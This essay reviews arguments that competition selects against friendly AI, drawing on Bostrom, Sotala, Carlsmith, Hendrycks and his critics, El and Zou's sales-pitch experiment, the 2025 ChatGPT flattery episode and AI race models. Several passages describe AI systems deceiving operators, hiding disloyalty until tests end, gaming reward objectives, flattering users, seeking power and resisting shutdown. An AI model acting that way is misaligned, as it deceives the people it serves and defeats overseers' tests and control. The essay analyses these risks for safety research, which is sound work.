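New types of agent can arise even when software is copied almost perfectly. Error-correcting codes can prevent nearly all copying errors, and an upload can check its copy before switching it on, but an agent can also change as it learns or when someone upgrades it, and modules that are harmless separately might behave differently in combination. Preventing all of this could mean banning experiments and freezing society. In any case, some people alive now would gladly make thousands of copies of themselves and give up leisure to get ahead, and Bostrom could not see a practical or ethical way to remove them.

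Under the growth formula, partial success helps little. If the friendly side starts with 999 systems for each unfriendly one instead of 99, it keeps its majority for 46 more years when s is 0.05, but for less than five more when s is 0.5. For a given s, each tenfold cut in the number of unfriendly systems adds the same number of years, so the problem is solved only if that number reaches zero and stays there. Bostrom still thought prevention useful in narrow cases, for example through a law against building powerful AIs with goals hostile to human values.

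The remaining option is to change the incentives. Bostrom did not regard this as propping up the weak, because laws, customs and other people's attitudes already help determine who prospers. A ban on outsourcing would work but would be wasteful, since outsourcing is often the most efficient way to do a job. He preferred to tax it and subsidise eudaemonic minds, so that companies would still outsource where the gains were largest. Not every other kind of agent would need to be taxed. Robots without feelings would be welcome if they made everyone richer and did not take over the resources that eudaemonic agents live on.

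With a tax that lowers the growth rate of unfriendly systems by τ a year, the ratio of friendly to unfriendly systems becomes R(0) × e^((τ − s)t). If τ equals s, the exponent is zero and the ratio stops falling. If τ is larger, the ratio rises. If τ is slightly smaller, the ratio still falls, but more slowly. With s = 0.5 and τ = 0.4, friendly systems keep their majority for 46 years instead of nine. The size of the tax needed depends on how fast unfriendly systems would grow without it. If they would grow at g = 1 by reinvesting everything they earn, a 5% tax on earnings offsets s = 0.05, and a 50% tax offsets s = 0.5.

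Subsidies for friendly systems work in the same way, but at first the tax on unfriendly systems can fund only small ones. When one system in a hundred is unfriendly, the tax it pays must be split among ninety-nine friendly systems.

Bostrom gave three reasons to doubt that people who value eudaemonic lives could sustain them simply by spending their own money. First, fitness-maximizers that became powerful enough could steal from eudaemonic agents, openly or by influencing governments. Second, eudaemonic agents might change their minds over time, or have descendants who did not share their tastes. Third, the survival of such agents is a *public good*, which everyone enjoys whether or not they contributed. Even if a million people want it, each may reasonably conclude that their own contribution makes no difference.

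### Why Bostrom thought it would take a singleton

A country that taxes its most efficient agents grows more slowly than one that doesn't. Selection then acts among countries, and the same formula applies. If the taxing countries begin with 90% of the world's AI economy and grow more slowly by s = 0.05, their share falls to half in 44 years. At s = 0.5, it takes 4.4 years. Bostrom added that governments might foresee this and drop the tax long before anybody overtook them.

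Bostrom concluded that only a singleton could keep such a policy going, because a singleton has no outside competitors. A dictatorship or other government could be a singleton, but so could a stable alliance of leading powers or a moral code shared widely enough to be self-enforcing. A treaty that its members could enforce would come close.

War might also produce a singleton, since the winning coalition would be one. Bostrom did not expect the sides to divide neatly into eudaemonic and non-eudaemonic agents. Advanced agents might be able to prove that they had permanently committed to one side, and coalitions would then bid for allies. Some eudaemonic agents could end up on the winning side with their safety guaranteed for good. But Bostrom thought it would be better to create a singleton without a war.

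Bostrom's argument assumes that the countries outside the agreement can grow without those inside it, which is often false. If nine-tenths of the world's customers and most of its chip factories are inside, the members can put a tariff on the outsiders' AI services or refuse to sell them chips. Either measure slows the outsiders' growth. A large coalition could therefore do part of a singleton's job for as long as it controlled something the rest of the world needed. It would have to act early, because this power shrinks along with its share of the economy.

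Bostrom argued that nobody had good grounds for ruling out either bad future, but he did not claim that either was the likely one. He also warned that a singleton could become a permanent, global, oppressive regime. Sotala was more pessimistic and expected every attempt to control evolution in this way to fail.

### From uploaded minds to friendly AGIs

Bostrom's agents are mostly uploaded people, and their loss would be a tragedy because their own lives are worth living. Applying his argument to friendly AGIs extends it. One difference is that a friendly AGI is valuable largely for what it does for others. An unconscious machine that works without rest, the kind of agent that wins in Bostrom's bad futures, could still be friendly and help people, for example by running a hospital very well.

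The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, illustrates the difference with parents who hire a security guard to protect their children. The guard does the work, the parents' values direct it, and the children benefit. An upload fills all three roles itself, so its values lose influence if it works less efficiently. With AGIs, different parties can fill these roles. According to Carlsmith, people will probably become hopelessly uncompetitive as workers, but their values won't necessarily lose, because highly competitive AIs could be working for those values.

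He also divides the safety cost into two parts. One comes from the difficulty of getting an AI to pursue any particular goal, and research could reduce that part to almost nothing. The other comes from the goal itself. For example, an AGI that refuses to lie will sometimes lose a contract to one that lies, however well its developers understand it.

Sotala's *14 objections against AI/Friendly AI/The Singularity answered* (2007) had already applied the argument to AI. In response to the suggestion that AIs should only give advice and leave all decisions to people, Sotala imagined two rival companies. One waits for its managers to approve each step, while the other lets its AI act alone. The second company reacts faster, so the temptation to remove people from the decisions is immense. Sooner or later somebody gives in, and the more powerful AI comes to dominate the harmless one. If an AI works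 for one minute and then waits ten for approval, it gets through one-eleventh as many steps as a rival that never waits.

Sotala did not think friendliness had to be the handicap that Bostrom's argument describes. He wrote that some people would want an AI to act independently precisely because it could be built to care about humanity. An AGI that avoids harm because of its own goals does not need to keep stopping for permission. The cost s may therefore be large when safety comes from human supervision and much smaller when it comes from the AGI's own character. Unfortunately, developers rely on supervision most when they are unsure about that character. Sotala added a note in 2022 that the article is outdated, but the trade-off between speed and approval is still familiar to people who have used AI agents at work.

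### The RNA that lost its genes

Sotala's later essay compares AGIs that do not have to respect human life and property to a molecule known as Spiegelman's monster. The molecule came from an experiment that Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) described in *An extracellular Darwinian experiment with a self-duplicating nucleic acid molecule*. They put the RNA of a virus into a test tube with the enzyme that copies it and a supply of raw materials. After it had multiplied, they moved a small sample to a fresh tube, and repeated this 74 times. Shorter strands took less time to copy, so any strand that lost an unnecessary stretch had an advantage. By the last transfer, the RNA had lost 83% of the original genome.

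Popular accounts usually report an even larger loss. Sotala says the genome shrank from 4,500 units to 220, and the review *Viruses and Evolution* (2019) gives 4,217 to 218, a loss of 95%, whereas a loss of 83% would leave about 700. Either way, selection removed most of the genome very quickly.

According to another review, *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution* (2016), the final RNA had lost all three of its genes but kept the sequence by which the copying enzyme recognises it. A strand without that sequence could not have multiplied. The RNA did not need its genes because the experimenters supplied the enzyme.

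A more recent experiment removed that free supply. In *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution* (2020), RNA in tiny droplets of water in oil had to carry the gene for an essential part of its own copying enzyme. Parasitic strands soon appeared that lacked the gene and relied on the enzyme the others produced. A parasite could be copied only in a droplet that also contained a host. The experiment produced a varied community of hosts and parasites rather than one stripped-down winner.

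Friendliness could be lost like the genes that disappeared or kept like the sequence that survived. As long as AGIs depend on human customers, power stations and courts, an AGI that nobody trusts may be unable to spread. If AGIs come to run their own factories and trade mainly with one another, they can drop friendliness without losing anything.

The test-tube work also illustrates Bostrom's preferred remedy and a danger in it. When Spiegelman's group added a little ethidium bromide, a chemical that hinders copying, a different RNA became dominant, and after 25 transfers it had three mutations that made it more resistant. Changing the environment changed the outcome, but selection favoured molecules that could get around the obstacle. A tax on unfriendly AGIs would likewise favour those that were good at passing for friendly, so it would work only as well as those enforcing it could tell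 the two kinds apart.

### Competing now and helping people later

One reply to Bostrom is that an agent with good values does not have to act on them while it is competing. It can grow as ruthlessly as its rivals, then use the resources it has gained to act on its values once the competition ends.

Two civilisations might race to settle an empty universe, one wanting to fill it with happy lives and the other wanting only to spread. The first can send out equally fast probes carrying an extra instruction to start building good lives once there are no more galaxies to claim. The instruction takes up a tiny part of each probe's memory. Even if it slowed the probes by one part in a trillion, they would be only a hundredth of a light year behind after their rivals had travelled ten billion light years. The gap would keep growing in an endless race, but this one ends because the expansion of the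 universe puts all but the nearer galaxies out of reach. Error-correcting codes could keep the instruction intact until then.

Under this reply, s is nearly zero for any value that can be pursued later. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is a more general version, and Carlsmith lists ways it could fail. One is that some agents, which he calls locusts, may want only to grow and consume. A locust would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner, so it would pull ahead of an agent that wanted to use the galaxy. Two ordinary rivals in a wasteful race could agree to slow down because both would gain, but a locust would have no reason to agree, because it wants the race itself. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require some limits on locusts, although the control needed to impose them also frightens him.

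Friendly AGIs also have to keep people alive throughout the competition, but they may be able to bear the cost if it is roughly fixed. Suppose that friendly systems spend a fixed sum on people each year, equal to 5% of their initial wealth, and that their wealth otherwise grows at a rate of 0.5 a year, as their rivals' does. After four years, that sum is less than 1% of their wealth. The ratio of friendly to unfriendly wealth falls from 99:1 to 89:1 and then stays there. This result depends on fast growth. At a growth rate of 0.05, the same sum would use up all the friendly systems' growth, and they would lose their majority after 92 years.

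Other costs of friendliness grow with the AGI's activities, so they do not shrink as a share of its wealth. An AGI that will not pollute rivers has to clean up after every new factory, and one that will not deceive people loses some business in every new market. An AGI that postpones these costs does the harm now. Postponement therefore works much better for supporting people than for avoiding harm to them.

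People would also struggle to decide which AGI to trust. A patient friendly AGI that competed as ruthlessly as an unfriendly one would behave just like it until the end, and the unfriendly one could make the same promise to be generous later.

### Whether competition could favour kindness

A more optimistic reply is that competition does not generally produce a single ruthless winner. Plankton compete intensely for the same sunlight and nutrients, yet the oceans contain a great variety of them. An organism has limited energy, so one that uses more for growth has less for defence, and each successful species creates opportunities for others to eat it, infect it or live off its waste.

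Biologists call one form of this *frequency-dependent selection*, in which a type does worse as it becomes more common. In the growth formula, s would then fall as unfriendly systems spread. For example, an AGI that cheats its trading partners may do well when cheating is rare and nobody checks. As cheating spreads, the others start to demand deposits, share blacklists and refuse to deal with strangers. If the advantage of cheating disappears when cheats make up 20% of the population, friendly systems stop declining at 80%. That would be enough if a friendly majority can protect people, but not if a single unfriendly system can destroy them.

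Human kindness is a product of competition. Groups whose members helped one another and punished cheaters could defeat groups that didn't, and affection, loyalty and anger at injustice helped hold the cooperative groups together. AGIs might have even stronger reasons to cooperate, since they could remember every past deal and perhaps inspect one another's code before making a new deal.

But this kind of cooperation evolves only when the parties have roughly equal power, interact repeatedly and gain from working together. AGIs could still meet these conditions among themselves long after people no longer did. Humans are a discouraging precedent, since they cooperate with one another on a vast scale but keep billions of chickens in cages. An AGI may also cooperate only because it has calculated that doing so benefits it. It would then stop as soon as the calculation changed, whereas a person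 who cares about a friend usually would not.

Carlsmith sees some hope even in a world of pure competition. Its inhabitants would still have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and any mind that can reflect on itself may be conscious. He is more doubtful that they would be kind to the weak, as people would need them to be.

Very strong cooperation could also produce a singleton. If AGIs can verify one another's commitments, or merge into one system with a compromise between their goals, joining the largest group may become more attractive than staying outside it. This would create the stable alliance that Bostrom described, even if no government had planned it. Its terms would reflect what each member could offer or threaten when it joined, so people would get much better terms by joining while AGIs still needed them.

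## Does the market select against friendly AI: Hendrycks and his critics

Bostrom's warning was about uploaded minds in a distant economy. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, applies similar reasoning to the products that AI companies already sell. He argues that competition among developers amounts to natural selection and will probably make the most influential AIs selfish.

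Hendrycks calls an AI *selfish* if it behaves in ways that spread its own design at the expense of others. Male lions are selfish in this sense when they kill cubs fathered by other males, as they often do, because the mother will then mate again sooner. The lions don't intend to spread their genes, and an AI wouldn't need bad intentions either. The definition is very broad. Hendrycks says that an AI that takes over a task and leaves somebody jobless is often behaving selfishly, but the power loom was selfish by that standard too. The AIs worth worrying about are those that deceive their operators, gather power or resist being switched off.

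### How AI development meets the conditions for selection

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later individuals must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes, and Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example. Internet Explorer lost its users because it was slow, unstable and insecure. Microsoft moved to Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome, so Chrome's design spread even though browsers have no offspring.

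AI products vary because hospitals, armies and advertising agencies want different things. They resemble their predecessors because developers reuse designs, data and training methods that worked before, even when they train a model from scratch. They spread at different rates because customers drop weak products and competitors imitate strong ones.

Hendrycks also relies on the Price equation, which describes how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next. If every variant passes the trait on unchanged, the equation is

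Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is the trait, w is the number of copies a variant leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance is positive when variants with more of the trait leave more copies. Suppose that half of all AI assistants flatter their users (z = 1) and half do not (z = 0), and that each flatterer leaves 1.2 copies while each of the others leaves 1. The covariance is 0.05 and w̄ is 1.1, so the flatterers' share rises from 50% to 54.5% in one product generation and to 86% after ten. The equation has no term for who chooses which variants are copied, and much of the later dispute is about that omission.

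### Why selfish traits would win

Many traits that help an AI spread, such as accuracy and a low price, are good for its users. But an AI that only appears useful sells just as well if customers can't tell the difference. An AI that runs a company's payroll and stock control is hard to switch off, so it may outlast a better one that is easy to remove. Hendrycks expects people to defend a charming AI companion even if it is doing harm.

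Loose rules can be an advantage too. One company might tell its AI agent never to break the law, while a competitor tells its agent not to get caught. When a crime is profitable and hard to detect, only the competitor's agent can commit it.

Hendrycks doubts that reciprocity, kinship or competition between groups will protect people once AIs no longer need their help. More intelligent AIs might turn out to be more moral, but people could rely on that only if moral truths exist, those truths are good for humans, and AIs act on them. An AI that aimed to maximize pleasure might replace people with digital minds that needed less space and energy.

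Hendrycks therefore thinks that a few careful developers would not change the result. If they build considerate AIs and others build ruthless ones that do more for the same price, the ruthless ones spread. He anticipates the objection that people, not nature, do the selecting, and replies that people who are nominally in control usually choose whatever keeps them competitive. He imagines a government at war that may knowingly accept a 10% chance of losing control of its autonomous weapons by giving them more freedom, because it sees certain defeat if it refuses while the enemy goes ahead.

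Hendrycks's historical evidence is that AI has become harder to understand as it has improved. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. AlphaZero later taught itself chess by playing millions of games, and large language models acquired abilities that their developers had not expected. This shows that developers will give up transparency for performance. It is weaker evidence that AIs are becoming selfish, since language models, unlike Deep Blue, can follow instructions in plain English and refuse some harmful requests.

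### Hendrycks's remedies and his doubts about them

Hendrycks recommends several layers of protection because he expects each to have flaws. Developers can design better training objectives, but AIs often find loopholes in them. In a boat-racing game, one AI learned to go round in circles hitting the same three targets. Its boat crashed into others and caught fire, but the AI scored more points than it would have by finishing the course. A system can also behave well only during tests, as Volkswagen's cars did when their software detected an emissions test.

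Developers could also give an AI an artificial conscience, a separate module that blocks immoral actions, and use other AIs to search its network for signs of deception. But even a perfect lie detector would miss an AI that believed a dangerous plan was safe. Hendrycks thinks selection could favour such self-deception, which is common in people. In one survey he cites, 94% of academics placed themselves in the top half of their field.

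Hendrycks's "AI Leviathan" is a coalition of AIs that opposes any AI that tries to seize power, much like the friendly majority in Yudkowsky's majoritarian case. It would fail if one AI were stronger than all the others combined, or if the members colluded against people. Hendrycks would keep the coalition dependent on humans, but he expects selection to erode that dependence because AIs could work more efficiently without it.

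He also wants regulation like that of American aviation, where deaths on commercial flights fell by 95% in two decades. Aviation regulators learned from crashes, but he thinks AI regulators must act before the first disaster. He advises against giving AIs rights for the next several decades, because rights would make it harder for people to control which AIs spread. Salib and Goldstein recommend the opposite, since they think rights would give AIs a reason to keep the peace. Hendrycks's most ambitious proposal is for companies and countries to cooperate closely enough to end the competitive pressure.

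### The comparison with domesticated animals

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich object that this argument uses "natural selection" in two senses. Lewontin's conditions are broad enough to include deliberate breeding, but the selfishness Hendrycks expects is typical of *blind* selection, in which nobody plans the outcome. Dogs vary, inherit their parents' traits and leave different numbers of puppies, so they meet all three conditions. Yet many breeds are gentle and obedient, because people killed aggressive dogs or did not let them breed.

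Boudry and Friederich consider animals domesticated when people control their reproduction. By that standard, AI is domesticated so far, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and copying itself with small variations. Engineers also borrow ideas from rival products and redesign whole systems at once, whereas natural evolution mostly proceeds by small changes that parents pass to their offspring. Boudry and Friederich conclude that AI development is only marginally Darwinian, and that nobody has made a convincing case that it will favour selfishness.

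They do not claim that a domesticated AI is safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could develop AIs to kill. This is an important concession because a market that favours obedience does not necessarily favour friendliness.

Boudry and Friederich also deny that competition has to make a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete for passengers who care a great deal about safety. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, the legal settlements helped bankrupt the company. Nuclear power became one of the safest sources of energy, although critics had predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety.

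These industries probably became safer for different reasons. Passengers can die in a crash, so they have a strong reason to avoid an airline with a bad record. A nuclear plant's customers may live hundreds of miles away, and they get the same electricity whether or not the plant is safe, so nuclear safety depended more on regulators. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI may be harder to regulate, because it has many more uses than a reactor and nobody fully understands how it works. They point out that farmers also bred crops for millennia without understanding genetics, although some of the potatoes they bred turned out to be poisonous.

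Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's warning for AIs that "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for money and computing time. Selection could then favour AIs that seek power and resist being switched off. Even so, Boudry and Friederich think very intelligent AIs might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection, though Bostrom's fitness-maximizers could still outgrow the rest.

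### Where the two sides disagree

Both sides agree that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions and that AIs that reproduced freely would be dangerous. They disagree mainly about the earlier period, when people still decide which AIs to copy.

Boudry and Friederich regard developers, customers and regulators as the breeders. Hendrycks thinks they have much less choice than a dog breeder, because they lose out to competitors if they choose anything but performance. Developers differ in how much choice they have. One with large profits and loyal customers can afford safety measures that would ruin one about to run out of money.

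Hendrycks and his critics also disagree about which traits people will select for in AI. Boudry and Friederich expect customers and regulators to demand safety, so a deceitful AI would sell badly. Hendrycks expects buyers to want results above all, and an AI that bends the rules may deliver better ones.

The domestication comparison is weakest when buyers can't see the trait they are paying for. Boudry and Friederich themselves quote Darwin's remark that man "can act only on external and visible characters". Unlike a puppy whose breeder is watching for aggression, an advanced AI might know which trait its developer was testing for and hide it.

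Suppose a developer tests 1,000 versions of a model and 100 of them are disloyal. Ten of the disloyal versions can recognise a test and behave well until it ends. The developer discards the other 90, so the disloyal share falls from 10% to about 1%, which is the kind of improvement domestication should bring. But every disloyal version that remains is good at hiding it, and the developer may now trust the whole group more.

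Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument is circular, because an AI would hide selfish aims only if it already had some. For natural selection to be responsible, the selfishness would also have to build up over many generations without the developers noticing and stopping it. They are right that the tests in this example did not make any version disloyal. But a badly designed training objective could have done so, and the tests would still have removed the clumsy liars and kept the skilled ones. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that a catastrophe caused by deceptive AI would be no easier to bear even if natural selection were not to blame.

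### An experiment with simulated customers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether AIs become less honest when they compete for an audience. They had two small open-weight language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from the biographies of American congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 training items and 1,024 test items. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

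GPT-4o mini played the audience, in the roles of 20 characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two messages, commented on them and picked one. In one method, El and Zou trained the model to write more like the message most characters picked. In the other, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the characters' comments. Neither method rewarded dishonesty directly. Another model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages for several faults.

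After text-feedback training, Llama won 55.9% of its sales contests against its untrained version, and Qwen won 57.5% of its social media contests. The table gives the percentage of messages with each fault before and after that training. El and Zou also repeated the experiment with an audience of characters described only by age, sex, income, education and whether they lived in an urban or rural area. The last column gives the relative change for that audience, averaged over both models and both training methods.

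| Fault | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after | Change with the other audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales claims | 0.9%, 1.3% | 2.3%, 2.6% | +18% |
| Populist language in speeches | 26.7%, 29.9% | 23.0%, 25.0% | +19% |
| Invented numbers in speeches | 5.7%, 7.2% | 5.1%, 6.4% | 0% |
| Invented numbers in posts | 1.7%, 4.8% | 7.8%, 5.5% | +9% |
| Posts encouraging unsafe acts | 1.6%, 1.9% | 1.0%, 1.4% | −6% |

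With the original audience, nine of the ten rates rose. In one pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, which the product description did not mention. In a post about a bombing, it changed the number of deaths from 78 to 80.

El and Zou's abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training methods, and the 14% rise amounts to only about three more misleading pitches per thousand. Under text feedback, Qwen's misleading claims rose by 40% while its sales hardly improved. With the other audience, the trained models still beat their untrained versions even though two of the five faults did not increase on average, so competition can reward better writing without rewarding more lies.

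Some of the measures are also crude. The disinformation test counted any number that was not in the source, and the populism test looked for phrases such as "take back". Neither test can show whether an AI is secretly disloyal.

El and Zou also asked people to choose between pitches for 49 products. The 38 participants who passed the attention checks preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the result with simulated customers. But the participants could not check the claims and never received a product. A real customer who ordered a silicone case and got a hard plastic one could return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish false claims in this way. They also did not test whether the false claims led to the sales.

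Even with these limits, the experiment is a problem for a simple version of the domestication argument. People controlled every step and told the models to be truthful, but the models usually became less truthful. Darwin described something similar, which he called unconscious selection, in which people alter a breed without meaning to by keeping the animals they like best.

Suppliers can refuse this kind of training. OpenAI's service rejected El and Zou's attempt to train a model on election material, though it accepted the sales and social media tasks. A seller could avoid refusal by using an open-weight model. Each training run in the study took only one or two hours on a single graphics processor.

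### When ChatGPT flattered its users

A similar problem appeared in April 2025 in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and users soon posted examples of it praising terrible ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. The company later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that limited flattery. Some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and OpenAI released it.

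Hendrycks had warned two years earlier that training AIs on human approval could teach them to say what users wanted to hear. The withdrawal also supports Boudry and Friederich, because the developer, like a breeder, noticed a bad trait and stopped copying the model that had it.

The correction was quick partly because the flattery was so obvious that anyone could show it in a screenshot, and partly because OpenAI could replace the model for everyone at once. Slightly milder flattery might have raised the ratings without causing a scandal. If the model had been open-weight, OpenAI could not have recalled the copies other people were running.

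### What buyers will pay for

A market rewards honesty when cutting corners loses the seller money on average. If a seller gains g from each sale by cutting a corner, has a chance d of getting caught, and loses L when caught, cutting the corner pays when g > dL. For example, if it saves $2 and an angry customer costs the seller $100, it pays only when the chance of getting caught is below 2%.

Competition should therefore favour reliability that customers can check. A company soon notices if its bookkeeping AI produces totals that don't match its bank statements, or if its programming agent writes code that doesn't run. Here d is close to one, and a developer can gain customers by making its AI more dependable. Some safety work will therefore pay for itself.

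Harm to other people is different, because the customer may benefit from it. An AI that sets rents for landlords, for example, might learn to keep rents high by coordinating with competing landlords' AIs. The landlords like this, so L is zero unless tenants can sue or a government imposes fines. Without such penalties, competition favours the harmful AI even though its buyers know exactly what it does.

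Buyers would pay to avoid an AI that might turn against them, but only if they could identify it. An AI that does excellent work for five years while waiting for a chance to seize power looks the same as a loyal one, so d is close to zero until it acts. If loyalty costs extra to build or verify, a developer that skips the expense can charge less. An auditor who could inspect a mind directly, as Bostrom imagined, would give developers a commercial reason to make loyal AIs.

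## Why developers cut safety when they race: the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

A developer may know which precautions would make its system safer and want to take them, but still skip them because a rival could finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this problem. The journal *AI & Society* published a version of the paper in 2016.

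In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e (*enmity*) is how much the team minds losing. A team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

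Armstrong and colleagues look for the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own choice. Teams might reach it step by step, each dropping a few precautions in response to the others.

### Two teams that know each other's strength

Suppose the full set of precautions takes ten months, so s = 0.2 means two months of precautions. A leader two months ahead of its only rival then has a lead of D = 0.2 on the same scale.

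If the follower lets the leader win, the leader's AI succeeds with probability s₁ and the follower gets 1 − e when it does. That is worth s₁(1 − e) on average. To win instead, the follower has to make up the lead by cutting its own safety to just below s₁ − D, which is also roughly its chance of success. Cutting therefore pays when

s₁ − D > s₁(1 − e), or s₁ > D/e.

The leader can maintain a safety level of at most D/e. If D/e is above 1, the leader can be completely safe. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result.

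| With D = 0.2 | e = 1 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's safety, D/e | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Follower's safety, D/e − D | 0 | 0.2 |
| Chance of disaster | 80% | 60% |

At e = 1, the leader can spend only its two-month lead on precautions. At e = 0.5, it can spend four months, because the follower gets some benefit from a rival's success and is less willing to risk a disaster to win. In both cases, the follower stays just close enough to win if the leader spends any longer on precautions.

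At e = 0.5, both teams would prefer an agreement to maintain full safety. The leader would still win and would get 1 instead of 0.4, while the follower would get 0.5 instead of 0.2. But if the leader maintained full safety without an agreement, the follower could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.8.

The model assumes that each month of precautions adds the same amount to the chance of success, which is probably too pessimistic because the first few weeks of testing may catch the worst faults. If the chance of success were the square root of s, the leader's two months at e = 1 would give it a 45% chance of success instead of 20%.

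### More teams, more enmity and more information

In the general version, each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ. Dropping every precaution helps a team as much as one point of capability, so µ measures how much capability matters compared with taking risks. When µ is close to zero, capability hardly matters and the teams take no precautions.

The outcome also depends on what the teams know. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses s = µ/(en), or full safety if that is above 1. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount x raises its chance of winning by x/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. But the cut also adds x to the risk of disaster in the one race in n that the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en).

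If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), so weak teams take the biggest risks. If the teams know everyone's capability, the leader chooses D/e, as before. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Enmity | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 4, two teams | µ = 4, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 50% | 80% | 0% | 20% |
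| Nobody's capability | 0.5 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 1 | 67% | 83% | 8% | 33% |
| Only their own | 0.5 | 56% | 72% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's | 1 | 67% | 83% | 23% | 45% |
| Everyone's | 0.5 | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

More enmity makes a disaster more likely, and more teams usually do too. The exception in the table is the fourth row, where five teams are slightly safer than two when µ = 4. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

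Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. Teams are safest when they know nobody's capability, including their own, because each then plans for an average race. A leader that knows its rival is right behind drops almost all its precautions. But knowing every team's capability is sometimes safer than knowing only one's own. With µ = 1 and e = 0.5, it lowers the risk for two teams from 56% to 42%.

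In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real developers were close to complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now publish test scores with almost every release, which moves them toward the bottom rows of the table, although some capabilities remain hidden in unreleased models. Outside testers face a trade-off, because publishing how capable a system has become warns the public but also shows rival developers how far behind they are.

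Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, sharing technology and agreeing on common aims. They also suggest that teams could sometimes keep their progress secret, but admit that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

Among companies, e depends largely on how much the runner-up earns. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, points out that being first is not always an advantage, because companies that enter a market later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If second place is nearly as profitable as first, companies have little reason to cut safety to win.

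### When every team deploys its system

In the model, the race ends when the first AI arrives, and only the winner's safety matters. This assumption fits a fast take-off. But if several AGIs arrive within months of one another, the developers who finish later will probably deploy their systems too, so their safety will matter too.

At e = 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the follower's is 0.2. If both teams deploy and the systems fail independently, the chance of a good outcome depends on how many of them must be safe:

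| What a good outcome requires | e = 1 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The first system is safe | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Both systems are safe | 0 | 0.08 |
| At least one system is safe | 0.20 | 0.52 |

These figures assume that the teams behave as they would in a race with one winner. If they know that both systems will be deployed and that both must be safe, their incentives change. Suppose that the leader commits itself to a safety level s₁ and the follower then chooses its own. If the follower accepts second place, it has no reason to hurry. It can make its system completely safe and get s₁(1 − e). If it cuts its safety to win, it gets about s₁(s₁ − D), because the leader's system could still cause a disaster. Cutting pays only when

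s₁ − D > 1 − e.

With D = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader can now maintain a safety of 0.7, and the follower takes every precaution. The chance of a good outcome is 0.7, up from 0.4 in the original race. Cutting corners to win is less attractive to the follower because winning no longer protects it from its rival's system.

This improvement is fragile. At e = 1, the follower gets nothing from coming second in a safe race, so it has no reason to make its own system safe. The leader also has to be able to commit to a level of precaution. Otherwise, the leader will take more precautions once the follower gives up, which tempts the follower to try again, and their choices never settle.

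The follower also has to believe that the race is over. Askell and colleagues note that AI development may be a perpetual race, in which companies compete to stay ahead without a final winner. The follower then keeps hurrying because it could be first with the next model. Economists have found that such races tend to leave one company far in front. That company has time to be careful, but the world then depends on a single developer.

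### Why a bigger disaster may not slow the race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025; current draft May 2026) argues that developers might not slow down however bad the possible disaster is. In the earlier model, a disaster is worth zero. In Tan's, the harm can be arbitrarily large, and both players suffer it whoever caused it. The players choose when to deploy instead of how many precautions to take, but waiting has a similar effect because it leaves more time for safety research.

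Suppose that AGI is worth V to the first player to deploy it and nothing to the other. Deployment costs I, the AGI is safe with probability π, and a disaster costs each player H. Then

leader's payoff = πV − (1 − π)H − I

follower's payoff = −(1 − π)H.

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V exceeds I/π, no matter how large H is.

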